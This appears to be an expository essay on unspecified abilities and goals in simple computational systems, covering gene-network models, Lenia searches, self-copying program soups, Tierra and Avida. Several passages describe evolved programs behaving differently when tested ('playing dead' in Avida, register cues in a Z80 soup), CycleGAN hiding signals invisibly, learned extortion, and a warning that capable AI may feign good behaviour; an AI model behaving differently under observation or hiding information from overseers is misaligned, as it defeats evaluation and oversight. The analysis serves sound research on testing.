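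The causal test can also be too strict for practical purposes. If we changed the rules of Go, AlphaGo's trained network would not adapt by itself, so the network alone would fail the test. Yet anyone playing against it under the normal rules would do well to assume it was trying to win. Kenton and colleagues reply that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them, so we should usually include that process when we look for goals.

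Failing to detect an AI system's goal could be dangerous. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good aims as systems become more capable, because a system with harmful aims may behave helpfully for as long as doing so serves those aims. This is a good reason to examine a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour, but not to assume that it has a goal. The same paper describes current evidence of deliberate scheming by AI as limited, often anecdotal, and difficult to interpret without clear hypotheses and controls.

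Ratings of goals may also come to affect how people regulate AI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that rates AI systems on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. They derived these five dimensions partly from American court cases about intent, and the levels serve as thresholds for managing risk. At level 0 on the purpose scale, a system has no representation of a goal and its behaviour is purely reactive. Clustering fits both parts of this description, but the thermostat fits only the second, because its dial setting represents a goal.

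We can often recognise and use a competence without attributing a goal to the program. An engineer who knows that selection cells collect to the left of bubble cells with the same number can use that fact whether or not the cells are aiming at anything. But thinking in terms of goals can give researchers ideas for experiments. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin looked for delayed gratification in sorting arrays because psychologists look for it in animals, and few programmers would have thought of measuring it.

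### The cost of finding goals everywhere

A test can also be too generous, because almost any system optimises something. Whatever a system does, we can invent a goal of doing that, and the system will achieve it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic system can get the maximum score if the goal can refer to the system's own actions. Their remedy is to define goals in terms of the system's effects on the world, such as where the mouse ends up. Another remedy is to penalise complicated goals, so that the penalty for an invented goal outweighs how much of the behaviour it explains.

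Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, do not think such remedies are enough. They imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, so wandering at random gets it there as well as anything else would. They say that whether this mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how we set up the model. But if all the options serve the goal equally well, MEG gives every mouse a score of exactly 0, because the model of a goal-seeker then predicts random choices for every value of *β*.

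Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that goes for a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The suggestion that the sorting arrays have a goal of reaching an aggregation value of 0.69 has the same difficulty, since the same runs would fit a goal of clustering as much as the rules allow. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, and that a score only describes how well a formal model fits a system.

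Experiments can rule out some of the possible descriptions of a system's goal. If we hold a candle near a thermostat's sensor, the heater switches off while the rest of the room gets cold. This shows that the thermostat controls the temperature at the sensor, which is normally close to that of the room. No experiment can rule out every alternative description, but an observer only needs to rule out those that would lead to different predictions in the situations that matter.

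Rajcic and Søgaard also discuss a method from Tom Everitt and colleagues for avoiding confusion between a lack of ability and the lack of a goal. Everitt and colleagues first measure what a system can do, then work out the best it could achieve with those abilities, and compare this with its actual behaviour. By this standard, a thermostat with a weak heater can be fully directed towards 21 degrees even if the room never gets above 16.

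Interaction is a further difficulty for measures like MEG, which treat everything outside the system as a fixed environment. When two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. Rajcic and Søgaard note that methods for handling this quickly become impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. A sorting array contains 100 cells that all affect one another, but their rules are fixed and simple. Researchers can therefore avoid much of this difficulty by changing one rule at a time and rerunning the program, which is harder to do with mice.

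## Models of gene networks: learning found by training and by automated search

Levin's group has also looked for learning in models that biologists built for other purposes. A *gene-regulatory network* is a set of genes that turn one another's activity up or down. A model of one is a short list of equations for calculating each gene's activity at the next moment from the current activity of all the genes. Someone who models a plant's daily clock, for example, wants the equations to reproduce the clock and has no reason to ask whether they can also learn.

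### A network of three genes

Biswas, Clawson and Levin (2022), in *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models*, generate artificial networks from a single equation. In slightly different letters, the activity *x*<sub>*i*</sub> of gene *i* changes like this:

*x*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t* + Δ*t*) = (Δ*t*/*τ*<sub>*i*</sub>) *f*(*w*<sub>*i*1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>*i*2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + ... + *b*<sub>*i*</sub>) + (1 − Δ*t*/*τ*<sub>*i*</sub>) *x*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*)

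The weight *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the effect of gene *j* on gene *i*, positive if it activates and negative if it represses. The number *b*<sub>*i*</sub> sets the gene's activity when nothing regulates it, and *τ*<sub>*i*</sub> sets how slowly it reacts. A common choice for *f* is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>), which turns any total *z* into a number between 0 and 1. At each step, the gene's activity moves a small part of the way towards the value of *f*.

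Here is a network with three genes, A, B and R. It is not from the paper, but its numbers are within the ranges used there.

| Gene | Effect of A | Effect of B | Effect of R | *b* | *τ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| R | −4 | −1 | 0 | 7 | 1 |

Biswas and colleagues train such networks in the way Ivan Pavlov trained dogs. A dog salivates at food. If a sound accompanies the food often enough, the dog will salivate at the sound alone. In the network, one gene takes the place of the food (the *unconditioned stimulus*), another the sound (the *neutral stimulus*) and a third the salivation (the *response*). To stimulate a gene, the experimenters hold its activity at 100 times the highest value it reached in a long undisturbed run, or at a hundredth of the lowest. The response counts if its average activity at least doubles or halves compared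 with the rest period before. The protocol has three steps:

1. Check that the unconditioned stimulus changes the response and that the neutral one does not.
2. Stimulate both together, then let the network rest.
3. Stimulate the neutral gene alone and see whether the response now changes.

With A as the food, B as the sound and R as the salivation, the three-gene network passes:

| Situation | A | B | R |
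|---|---|---|---|
| At rest before training | 0.07 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| B stimulated | 0.07 | 4.74 | 0.88 |
| A stimulated | 7.07 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| At rest after training | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| B stimulated again | 0.93 | 4.74 | 0.19 |

The equations are the same in every row, and training changed only A's activity. Because A activates itself, it has two stable levels, 0.07 and 0.93, with a tipping point at 0.5. Stimulation pushes A past the tipping point, and it stays at the upper level. While A is at the lower level, B is too weak to overcome R's strong basal activity, but at the upper level A cancels about half of that activity and B can overcome the rest.

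*Improvement of the memory function of a mutual repression network* describes memory in cells as a system's switch to another steady state in response to a signal, where it remains after the signal has gone. *Structural determinants of soft memory in recurrent biological networks* (2025) calls memory "soft" when it is held in a network's activity rather than in changes to its connections. An oscillating network can also keep a trace of a past signal in the timing of its cycle, so memory does not require a second steady state.

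### Did the pairing matter?

Anyone who traces the three-gene example will notice that B has no effect on A. Stimulating A alone would therefore have left the network in exactly the same state, and B would have worked just as well afterwards. The network has learned something, but not that A and B go together. Biswas and colleagues have a separate name for this case, and they test for five kinds of memory in all:

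| Kind of memory | Training | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus-based | Unconditioned stimulus alone | Response stays changed |
| Pairing | Both stimuli together | Response stays changed |
| Transfer | Unconditioned stimulus alone | Neutral stimulus now works |
| Associative | Both stimuli together | Neutral stimulus now works |
| Consolidation | Both stimuli together | Neutral stimulus works, but only after a further rest |

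The published test for associative memory does not require a network to fail the test for transfer memory, so the three-gene network passes both. Food alone can make an animal more responsive to everything, so psychologists give some animals the food without the sound as a control. The equivalent here would be to count the combinations of genes that pass the associative test and fail the transfer test, because only those need the two stimuli to be paired.

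### Thirty-five published models

Biswas and colleagues ran the tests on 35 models from BioModels, an online repository. The models cover proteins and other molecules as well as genes. The researchers tried every way of assigning the three roles in each model, which gives 6 combinations for three molecules and 720 for ten. They found some kind of memory in 31 models, although in their discussion they attribute it to all 35. They found stimulus-based memory in 30. They report how common each kind of memory is as a share of the combinations that pass the first step, and there can be very few of these. For example, one three-molecule model scored 50% because two combinations passed and one of them showed memory.

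That model describes a signalling protein called MAPK, which enzymes activate by attaching two phosphate groups. When the experimenters held the form with two phosphates at 100 times its maximum, the form with one phosphate rose, and it kept rising after they stopped. Biswas and colleagues count this as memory and suggest feedback loops as a possible cause. But attaching and removing phosphates only converts one form of the protein into another, whereas holding one form that high adds protein to the simulation. Unless the model includes some way of breaking the protein down, the extra stays, and some of the lasting change could be due to this extra protein. One could test this by scaling the total back to its original amount after the stimulus, keeping the proportions of the three forms, and seeing whether the change persists.

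The memories did not depend much on the exact stimulus. When stimuli were 10 or 50 times the maximum, 52% of the models kept the same number of memories, and random noise raised the amount of memory by 20% on average. But of the 30 models with stimulus-based memory, twelve lost more than half of it when the researchers waited 10 to 100 times longer, and eight lost all of it, so the "memory" in those eight may just have been a slow return to normal.

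### What random networks can do

The study's null model is a set of random networks, each with ten genes and about as many connections as the biological models. (Their number is 500 in the text but 2,000 in the caption of the main comparison.) The biological models showed more memory of every kind except associative memory. This exception qualifies the abstract's conclusion that random networks "do not show similar memory behavior", because associative memory is the kind that corresponds to Pavlov's experiment.

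The group's first study, *Gene regulatory networks exhibit several kinds of memory* (Biswas, Manicka and colleagues, 2021), used networks whose genes were either on or off. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* (2023) reports that it found much less learning in random networks, and takes that as a sign that evolution favours the ability to learn. For associative memory, the later and more realistic models don't support that conclusion. Random networks were also better at holding two associative memories at once. When trained on both together, about half of the random networks kept both, compared with two of the biological ones.

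Evolution may not explain the cases where the biological models did better. Every random network follows the equation above, in which an artificially raised activity falls back once the stimulus ends. The published models use many kinds of equations, and if a model's equations only convert material from one form to another, whatever a stimulus adds stays in the model. Comparing each published model with versions of itself that have shuffled parameters or connections but the same type of equation would remove this difference.

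Researchers hope to change how cells respond to drugs without editing genes. Biswas and colleagues looked for *habituation*, in which the response shrinks by at least a third from one stimulus to the next, as when a drug loses its effect. All 27 models they could test had at least one combination that habituated. In 17, stimulating another molecule restored the response. Levin and Biswas (2022) claim medical uses of these memory properties in a patent application filed for Tufts, *Methods for Modulating the Function of Biological Regulatory Networks*. All of these results come from simulations, and Biswas and colleagues say their main limitation is that a network in a living cell may behave differently from a model in isolation.

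### Causal emergence after training

In 2025 Federico Pigozzi, Adam Goldstein and Levin reported that conditioning also raises the *causal emergence* of gene-network models. Causal emergence is roughly the amount of information about the network's future that the whole carries but its parts do not. Under one exact definition, from *Reconciling emergences* (2020), a feature of the whole system shows causal emergence of order *k* if it helps predict the system's future beyond what any group of *k* parts can do on its own.

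Two coins are enough to satisfy this definition for *k* = 1. Both start on random sides. In each round, someone tosses the first coin, then places the second so that the number of heads stays odd if it was odd and even if it was even. Seeing only one coin leaves all four arrangements equally likely in the next round, but knowing only whether the number of heads is odd rules out two of them. The odd-or-even count therefore gives one bit of information about the next round that neither coin provides alone.

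A system can have a positive score even when a complete description of its parts already determines every feature of the whole. In the example, anyone who sees both coins knows whether the number of heads is odd. Similarly, in a gene network with fixed equations and no noise, the next state follows from the present activities of all the genes. A rise in causal emergence means that information about the future has become more spread out over the network, but the equations alone still determine how the network behaves.

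Researchers also disagree on how to measure causal emergence. *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* lists three approaches with different mathematical foundations, so a gain on one need not be a gain on the others. *Consilience in Causation* (2025), however, found causal emergence under every measure of causation it assessed. The effect was larger when the small-scale steps were noisy and when many states led to the same next state. Noiseless gene-network equations have only the second property. Some evidence also suggests that causal emergence tracks something useful. *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* (2026) links it in both directions to how well a brain-inspired network forecasts a changing environment.

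*AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models* (2025) describes a method for finding stimuli that erase a memory from a gene network while leaving every connection in place. The gains in causal emergence from training remained after the memory was erased, so causal emergence does not track the memory itself. Because the equations are fixed, a network returned to exactly its original state would behave as it did before training and have the same causal emergence. The erasing stimulus must therefore have removed the response but left the network in a state that is neither its original nor its trained one, where other traces of the training may survive.

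### Searching without a particular ability in mind

Biswas and colleagues tried every combination of molecules, but only for abilities that they had thought to define. *Curiosity-driven search* is a way to look for behaviour without listing it first. The experimenter decides which settings the program may vary and which measurements count as behaviour, then runs a few random settings and stores each one with its result. After that, the program repeats these steps:

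1. Sample a target behaviour at random from the range of possible measurements.
2. Find the stored run whose behaviour was nearest to the target.
3. Mutate the setting of that run slightly.
4. Run the system with the new setting.
5. Store the setting and the result, whether or not it came close to the target.

The targets mostly serve to spread the runs over different behaviours. In the three-gene network, suppose the setting is A's starting activity, between 0 and 10, and the behaviour is its final activity. Only starts below 0.5 lead to the lower level, so a random search would reach it in 5% of runs. Once a curiosity-driven search has stored one run of each kind, a random target between 0 and 1 is nearer to the lower level half the time, so about half of the new runs will be variations on the rare case. But the search has to find that case first, and ten random starts would miss it about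 60% of the time. As long as every stored run ends at the same level, the targets can't guide the search.

In *AI-driven automated discovery tools reveal diverse behavioral competencies of biological networks*, Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2025) apply this method to models of biological networks. They map the stable states that a network can reach, then disturb the network along the way and check which of those states it still reaches. The journal *eLife* rated the work "important" and its evidence "solid".

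### Moving patterns in Lenia

The same approach suits simulations whose possible patterns are too numerous to try by hand. Lenia, which Bert Wang-Chak Chan devised, is a smooth relative of the Game of Life. Each cell holds a number between 0 and 1 instead of being alive or dead. At every tick, the program computes a weighted average *u* of the cells in a surrounding disc, then adds a small multiple of

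*G*(*u*) = 2*e*<sup>−(*u* − *μ*)²/(2*σ*²)</sup> − 1

to the cell's value, cutting off anything below 0 or above 1. The cell grows if *u* is close to *μ* and shrinks otherwise. One well-known gliding pattern needs *μ* = 0.15 and *σ* = 0.015, which means that a cell grows only if *u* is between about 0.132 and 0.168. With such a narrow window, most random starts die out or spread into a texture, and for years people found Lenia's compact moving patterns largely by trial and error.

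Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, automated the search for compact patterns in Lenia that move, react to obstacles and stay in one piece. Their method combines a search for diverse behaviours with two machine learning techniques, gradient descent and a curriculum. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the result and adjusts the parameters accordingly. It works in Lenia because the rule is smooth, whereas cells in the Game of Life jump between alive and dead. The curriculum sets easy tasks before harder ones. The search found such patterns, which Hamon and colleagues describe as having a primitive form of "sensorimotor agency".

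Lenia's rule contains nothing about movement or obstacles, so it does not specify this ability. The researchers did specify it in their search, by making the ability to cope with obstacles a criterion for success. They discovered that Lenia's rule permits something they could already describe well. To show that a pattern can do more than the search required, researchers have to test it with disturbances that were not used in the search.

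### Letting a model judge what is interesting

Someone still has to turn "interesting" into a measurement. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) hands part of this job to a *foundation model*, a large neural network trained on broad data. The method, ASAL, can use CLIP, a model that converts pictures and sentences into lists of numbers so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. ASAL searches in three ways:

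- Given a description in words, it adjusts the simulation until the pictures it produces match the words.
- To find simulations that keep changing, it favours those whose later pictures differ from all their earlier ones.
- To map what a simulation can do, it collects settings whose pictures differ as much as possible from one another.

The searches covered systems including Lenia, the Game of Life and Boids, a simulation of flocking birds. They found forms in Lenia and Boids that the researchers had not seen before, and cellular automata that keep producing novelty as the Game of Life does. Someone names the result in advance only when ASAL starts from a description. Forms found by the other two kinds of search are therefore better candidates for unspecified abilities, though a new-looking form is a pattern and counts as an ability only if it survives changed conditions.

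*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes ASAL++, a system that automates a further human choice, the target of the search. A second model, Google's Gemma 3, proposes the next target, ASAL searches Lenia for a simulation that meets it, and the cycle repeats.

### What the choice of measurements leaves out

CLIP learned similarity from pictures and captions made by people, so ASAL is good at finding differences that people would see and describe. Two Lenia patterns that look identical but react differently to an obstacle would count as one discovery if no obstacle was present. The search also compares pictures taken at chosen moments, so it misses anything that happens between them or after the last one. Longer runs help, but no general rule can determine how long is enough, because no program can determine in every case whether another program will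 ever stop.

Curiosity-driven searches have the same limit in a simpler form, since they can only spread their runs over behaviours that someone chose to measure. In the three-gene network, a natural choice would be the final activity of R, the gene whose response matters. But R rests at 1.00 before training and 0.96 after it, so a search that measured only this would record the two states as nearly the same result. It could visit both thousands of times without detecting that the network responds to B in one of them.

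## Self-copying and evolving programs: abilities that appear over many generations

An automated search needs someone to decide what it should measure, but a population of programs that copy themselves does not. If copies sometimes contain errors, and some variants leave more copies than others, whatever helps a program leave copies becomes common. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, distinguish this natural selection from the more usual kind of digital evolution, in which a researcher writes a *fitness function*, a formula that scores each program, and breeds from the highest scorers. Natural selection inside a computer runs without any formula for what the researcher wants, so it can produce abilities nobody specified.

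### A soup of random programs

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, did not even supply the copying. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random characters each and let the programs alter one another. Their language, BFF, extends Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. A program and its data share one strip of characters, so a running program can overwrite itself. Two markers called heads point at places on the strip, and ten characters are instructions:

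| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `<` and `>` | Move head 0 one place left or right |
| `{` and `}` | Move head 1 one place left or right |
| `-` and `+` | Lower or raise the value at head 0 by one |
| `.` | Copy the character at head 0 to head 1 |
| `,` | Copy the character at head 1 to head 0 |
| `[` | If the value at head 0 is zero, jump forward to the matching `]` |
| `]` | If the value at head 0 is not zero, jump back to the matching `[` |

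The other 246 characters do nothing when executed, so a random program contains only 2.5 instructions on average. In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs the programs at random and joins each pair into a strip of 128 characters. It runs the strip from the left for a limited number of steps, cuts it in half and returns both halves to the soup. It also changes a few characters at random. The procedure itself does not copy whole programs or score them.

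Programs that copy themselves appeared anyway. One of them, tidied by the researchers, begins with `[[{.>]-]` and ends with the same characters in reverse, with only inert characters in between. Both heads start at the first character. The instruction `{` moves head 1 left, which takes it round to the far end of the strip. Then `.` copies the program's first character there, `>` moves head 0 to the second character, and `]` jumps back to repeat the loop. The next round copies the second character to the second-to-last place, and so on. After 64 rounds, the other program has become the original written backwards. The original reads the same in both directions, so this is an exact copy.

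To detect such programs, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues measured how repetitive the soup was in a way that simple monotony could not mimic. Their observable, *high-order entropy*, is

(information per character, judged from character frequencies alone) − (information per character after the best possible compression)

In a random soup, both terms are about 8 bits, so the score is about 0. If every program were a copy of one program with 64 different characters, the first term would be 6 bits and the second almost 0, so the score would be near 6. A soup of only zeros would score 0, because both terms would be 0. No program can compute the best possible compression in every case, so the researchers used an ordinary file compressor.

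The score jumps when a self-copier takes over. This happened within 16,000 epochs in about 40% of 1,000 runs, in a few of them almost at once. The researchers also tagged every character and followed the tags as programs copied them. In one run, they used the tags to trace the first self-copier to a single program at about epoch 2,355. Zeros then spread through the soup, and a zero stops the copying loop, so a new family of self-copiers eventually took over.

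### What caused the self-copiers

A self-copier might have been in the soup from the start, or a random mutation might have produced it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested both possibilities with 1,000 runs of each kind:

| Kind of run | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Usual conditions | 16,000 | about 40% |
| No mutation, fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | about 50% |
| Usual conditions, stopped early | 128 | 0.3% |
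| One hand-written self-copier added | 128 | 22% |

Self-copiers can arise without mutation. The last two rows also make it unlikely that most takeovers came from self-copiers present by chance in the starting soup. If such self-copiers spread as well as the hand-written one, three early takeovers in 1,000 runs suggest that at most about 14 starting soups contained one, yet about 400 runs eventually had a takeover. The researchers concluded that self-copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

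A later paper from the same Google team revises this. High-order entropy detects a takeover, but it misses a self-copier that appears and dies out. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, therefore test each program directly. They run it next to random characters, move whatever it has written into first position, and repeat this five times along several separate branches. A program counts as a self-copier if at least 48 of its 64 characters come through reliably. The team could then compare the soup with a null model that the first paper lacked, a process that simply generates random programs:

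| Source of programs | Programs tested per self-copier found |
|---|---|
| Running the soup | 5,000,000 |
| All characters equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Characters in the proportions the soup writes before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Half instructions, half other characters | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 counted among the instructions | 94,000 |

The soup does about six times better than uniform sampling, but worse than sampling with a better mix of characters. The value 64 helps because, in the variant tested, it makes the two heads more likely to start at matching places in the two programs. The paper reports this last gain as about 25 times, but its own figures give 53 times. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza had already found self-copying programs in another language, Lisp, by random search.

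Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction between programs is not an unusually powerful way to search, and their results support this with one qualification. Sampling replaces every character of a program at once, while an interaction changes only about one in 50 or 100. When the team mutated programs at a rate of one character in 100, using the soup's character proportions, they needed 19 million programs, almost four times as many as the soup. At that rate, random mutation matched or beat the soup only with the two character mixes that people had designed, whereas the soup had to reach a useful mix by itself.

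The takeover still requires interaction, because a program needs another program to copy itself onto. Knierim and colleagues also cancelled interactions that joined copied pieces beyond a set level of complexity. Self-copiers still appeared but no longer took over.

Whether self-copiers emerge and take over depends heavily on the language. In a version of Forth, where a single character can copy itself, they took over in almost every run within 1,000 epochs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw this happen in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, where their shortest hand-written self-copier took 60 characters. Nor did they see it in a related language with a 25-character self-copier. Yet a single self-copier placed in either soup often took over quickly. A language can therefore allow an ability that its random programs almost never reach, and watching runs from random starts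 would not reveal it. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes another limit, that the interpreter is fixed. BFF programs can rewrite themselves but cannot change what an instruction means.

### Parasites in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray began with a program that could already copy itself. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes his system, Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. The first program, called the ancestor, has 80 instructions. Each program can write only in its own memory and in the space reserved for its offspring, but it can read and run any other program's code. When memory fills up, the system removes programs, mostly old ones and those that make errors.

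Tierra's programs find code by pattern instead of by address. A call instruction comes with a short pattern of 0s and 1s, and the computer searches outwards for the nearest complementary pattern. The ancestor has the pattern 1111 at its beginning, 1100 at its copying routine and 1110 at its end. To reproduce, it locates its beginning and end, subtracts to get its length, reserves that much memory and calls the copying routine.

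If one bit flips in the copying routine's marker, 1100 can become 1110, which marks the end of the program. A program with this mutation measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those, leaving out the copying routine. The offspring cannot reproduce alone, but when it searches for the pattern 1100, the search continues beyond its own code and can find the copying routine of a nearby ancestor. The offspring's processor then runs that routine with the offspring's own position and length, so the borrowed code copies the offspring. Ray called such programs parasites. They harm their hosts only by competing with them for space and processing time.

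Ray tested this by running chosen combinations of programs together. The 45-instruction parasite and the ancestor coexisted indefinitely. Alongside a 79-instruction program that had evolved later, the parasite reproduced a little and then died out, so the newer program was immune. A 51-instruction parasite could overcome this immunity. Other programs, called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites' borrowing. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine never returns control and replaces the position and length stored in the parasite's processor with the hyper-parasite's own. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

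The ancestor was written only to copy itself. Ray told the University of Delaware magazine Messenger that he "had no idea" such types would appear. The magazine also reports that the smallest self-copier to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor.

Could someone have found the first parasite by reading the code? Each instruction has five bits, so there are only 400 ways to flip one bit of the ancestor. Running each mutant beside an ancestor for 10,000 instructions would have taken about 20 minutes on Ray's laptop. One can even estimate the waiting time. Ray's rates for copying errors and random flips together imply that the crucial bit flips somewhere in a full soup about once every three to five million executed instructions. (The paper does not make this calculation, but it does say that parasites typically appear within the first few million.)

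Immunity and hyper-parasites are harder to anticipate. A program that resists parasites has no advantage until there are parasites, and testing the 400 mutants beside ancestors would not have revealed resistance. Selection keeps changing which abilities matter, so nobody can draw up a complete list of tests from the ancestor's code.

### The same end by another route

Parasite code is common because of what it does, since programs with slightly different code leave fewer copies. The clusters in sorting arrays, by contrast, had no influence on the sorting rules. This still does not give the individual program a goal, because it follows its instructions and would keep following them even if they stopped working. By the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, the program together with the process that selected it is a better candidate for an agent.

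An experiment with missing instructions supports the same conclusion. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) used 524,288 random 32-byte programs for a simulated Z80, a real microprocessor. The programs were divided among 32 tasks, each requiring them to calculate a particular polynomial. Before a program could interact with a partner, it was tested on three inputs. It normally had a high chance of interacting if it passed and a 30% chance if it failed. Passing gave a program more opportunities to copy itself, but it still had to do the copying.

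The first self-copiers filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions, leaving no room for calculation. Later ones needed only a few bytes because they used LDIR, an instruction that copies a whole block of memory. When Cicala and colleagues removed LDIR and two related instructions from the language, the populations still evolved compact copying, using a loop built around LDD, which copies one byte at a time. This took much longer, and without the tasks the change was still incomplete after ten million epochs. The result fits William James's idea of reaching the same end by different means, although here successive generations find the means.

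### Playing dead in Avida

In Avida, another system of self-copying programs, those that perform certain calculations get more processing time and therefore copy themselves faster. Lehman and colleagues report that Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, tried to keep programs from evolving to copy faster. He wanted to study how programs evolve to withstand frequent mutations, and faster copying would have confused the results. So he paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

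Copying rates in the main population stayed level for a while, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test always supplied the same inputs, and that some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. These programs appeared to be "playing dead" in the test, but copied faster than their parents in the main environment.

Ofria changed the test so that its inputs varied in the same way as those in the main environment. This helped, but copying rates kept rising because programs began performing the rewarded calculations at random, only some of the time. A program that performed a calculation half the time had an even chance of seeming slow in the test, and if it survived, it still benefited from the calculation half the time. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any program that would have copied itself faster than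 its ancestors.

Ofria's own rule is enough to explain why the programs played dead, although the behavior sounds like deception. The rule deleted mutants that copied themselves quickly in the test and spared those that did so only elsewhere. The spared mutants then spread because they copied themselves quickly, and no program had to represent the test or aim to pass it.

Cicala and colleagues observed something similar under controlled conditions. In one set of experiments they charged programs for the time they spent on the polynomial test. A program that passed after *k* steps on average had a probability of

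1 − *Ck*/512

of being allowed to interact, where *C* sets the size of the charge. With *C* at 0.3, a program that took 256 steps would have a probability of 0.85. During the test, a storage location called register D held the input, a number from 0 to 15. During interactions it always held 0. In a minority of runs, programs evolved that stopped early only if D was not 0, and some lineages used D to skip their copying code during the test. They behaved one way when tested and another way when they met a partner, although nobody had told them which was which.

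The team ran 100 simulations at each of eight levels of charge, and this behaviour became more common as the charge rose. The correlation was clear but weak, at 0.21, where 1 is perfect. A simple way to check how much the programs depend on the cue would be to remove it by filling D with a random number from 0 to 15 during interactions.

### Tests that the tested system can respond to

If a test result decides which programs survive, the test is part of the environment in which they evolve. Selection then favours programs that do well both in testing and in ordinary use. If the behaviour that passes the test is a disadvantage in ordinary use, programs that can change their behaviour between the two conditions have an advantage, provided the conditions differ in some way the programs can respond to. The difference can be accidental, such as repeated inputs or the contents of a register.

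Making the conditions identical removes the cue, but Ofria's second attempt shows that this may not be enough. Repeating the test helps against random behaviour only up to a point. A program that performs a forbidden calculation half the time has about a 3% chance of passing five tests, while one that performs it a tenth of the time has a 59% chance. More testing therefore favours programs that perform it more rarely. That may be good enough if rare cases are harmless, but not if a single one is serious.

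It also helps to take some measurements that don't affect selection. Ofria noticed the problem because he was watching copying rates in the main population as well as in the test. If he had recorded only which mutants passed, he would have seen a steady supply of slow programs. A second test with fresh inputs, whose results didn't affect selection, would also have exposed the mutants that stopped copying only when given the original inputs.

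### Two collections of surprises

The Avida story is one of 32 that Lehman and colleagues chose from 90 submissions by researchers in digital evolution. The sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, August 2026), covers machine learning more widely. Researchers told 16 of its 26 accounts first-hand for the collection, and the rest come from interviews and publications.

Many of the stories report unwanted results that hardly count as abilities. For example, Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary program that had to repair a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, so the evolutionary program produced one that always returned an empty list. Two accounts in the newer collection are better examples of unspecified abilities.

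CycleGAN is a system of neural networks that learns to turn one kind of picture into another and back. Casey Chu and colleagues trained it on aerial photographs and maps. Its training rewarded maps that looked real and reconstructed photographs that matched the originals. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map made from it showed plain grey there, but the dots reappeared in the reconstructed photograph. The network had stored them in the map as variations too faint for people to see.

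The map had to contain the dots in some form, because the photograph could be reconstructed accurately from it. If two photographs that differed only in those dots produced the same map, they would also produce the same reconstruction, which would be wrong for at least one of them. Finding out how the map stored the dots required examining the pictures. The ability is unspecified because the training objective contains nothing about hidden signals.

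The other account involves the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. In a given round, a player always scores more by defecting, but both players score more if both cooperate than if both defect. Programs that learned independently ended up defecting. When researchers made programs take account of how their opponent was learning, a method called LOLA, the programs arrived at tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and defects only in response to a defection. A later method, M-FOS, arrived at extortion, in which the opponent can improve its own score only by improving the extortioner's score by more. Theorists had described this strategy only in 2012, and M-FOS was given no information about it. The researchers had specified that the programs should score well against an opponent that learns, but not how, so tit-for-tat counts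 as unspecified whether or not anyone regards it as a fault.

Both collections claim that such surprises are common. Lehman and colleagues call them "routine", and Dharna and colleagues call unexpected behaviour "commonplace in modern AI". Anecdotes cannot establish this, because researchers sent in the results they found memorable and the editors picked from those, leaving no count of the runs in which nothing odd happened. The editors chose 32 of 90 stories, a ratio that reflects their selectiveness rather than how often evolution surprises researchers. Surprises may also be undercounted, because nobody can submit one that went unnoticed. Lehman and colleagues call their selection "greatest hits" and acknowledge that surprise is subjective. They also warn of hindsight bias, which makes a result look obvious once someone has explained it.

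The Avida case is well documented and is enough to show that simple programs can evolve to behave differently during a test, even if they rarely do. Measuring how rarely would require repeating Ofria's original experiment many times with fixed inputs and counting the populations in which copying slowed only during the test. The soup experiments already have counts of this kind, but they apply to a particular language and set of conditions, and the gap between Forth and SUBLEQ shows that the rate can vary greatly between languages.

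## Small trained networks: skills and aims that the training code does not state

Evolution in Tierra and Avida produces programs that people can read one instruction at a time, but training a neural network produces a table of numbers, its weights. The network computes much like the three-gene model, with units in place of genes. Its programmer writes a second program that adjusts the weights, rather than typing them in.

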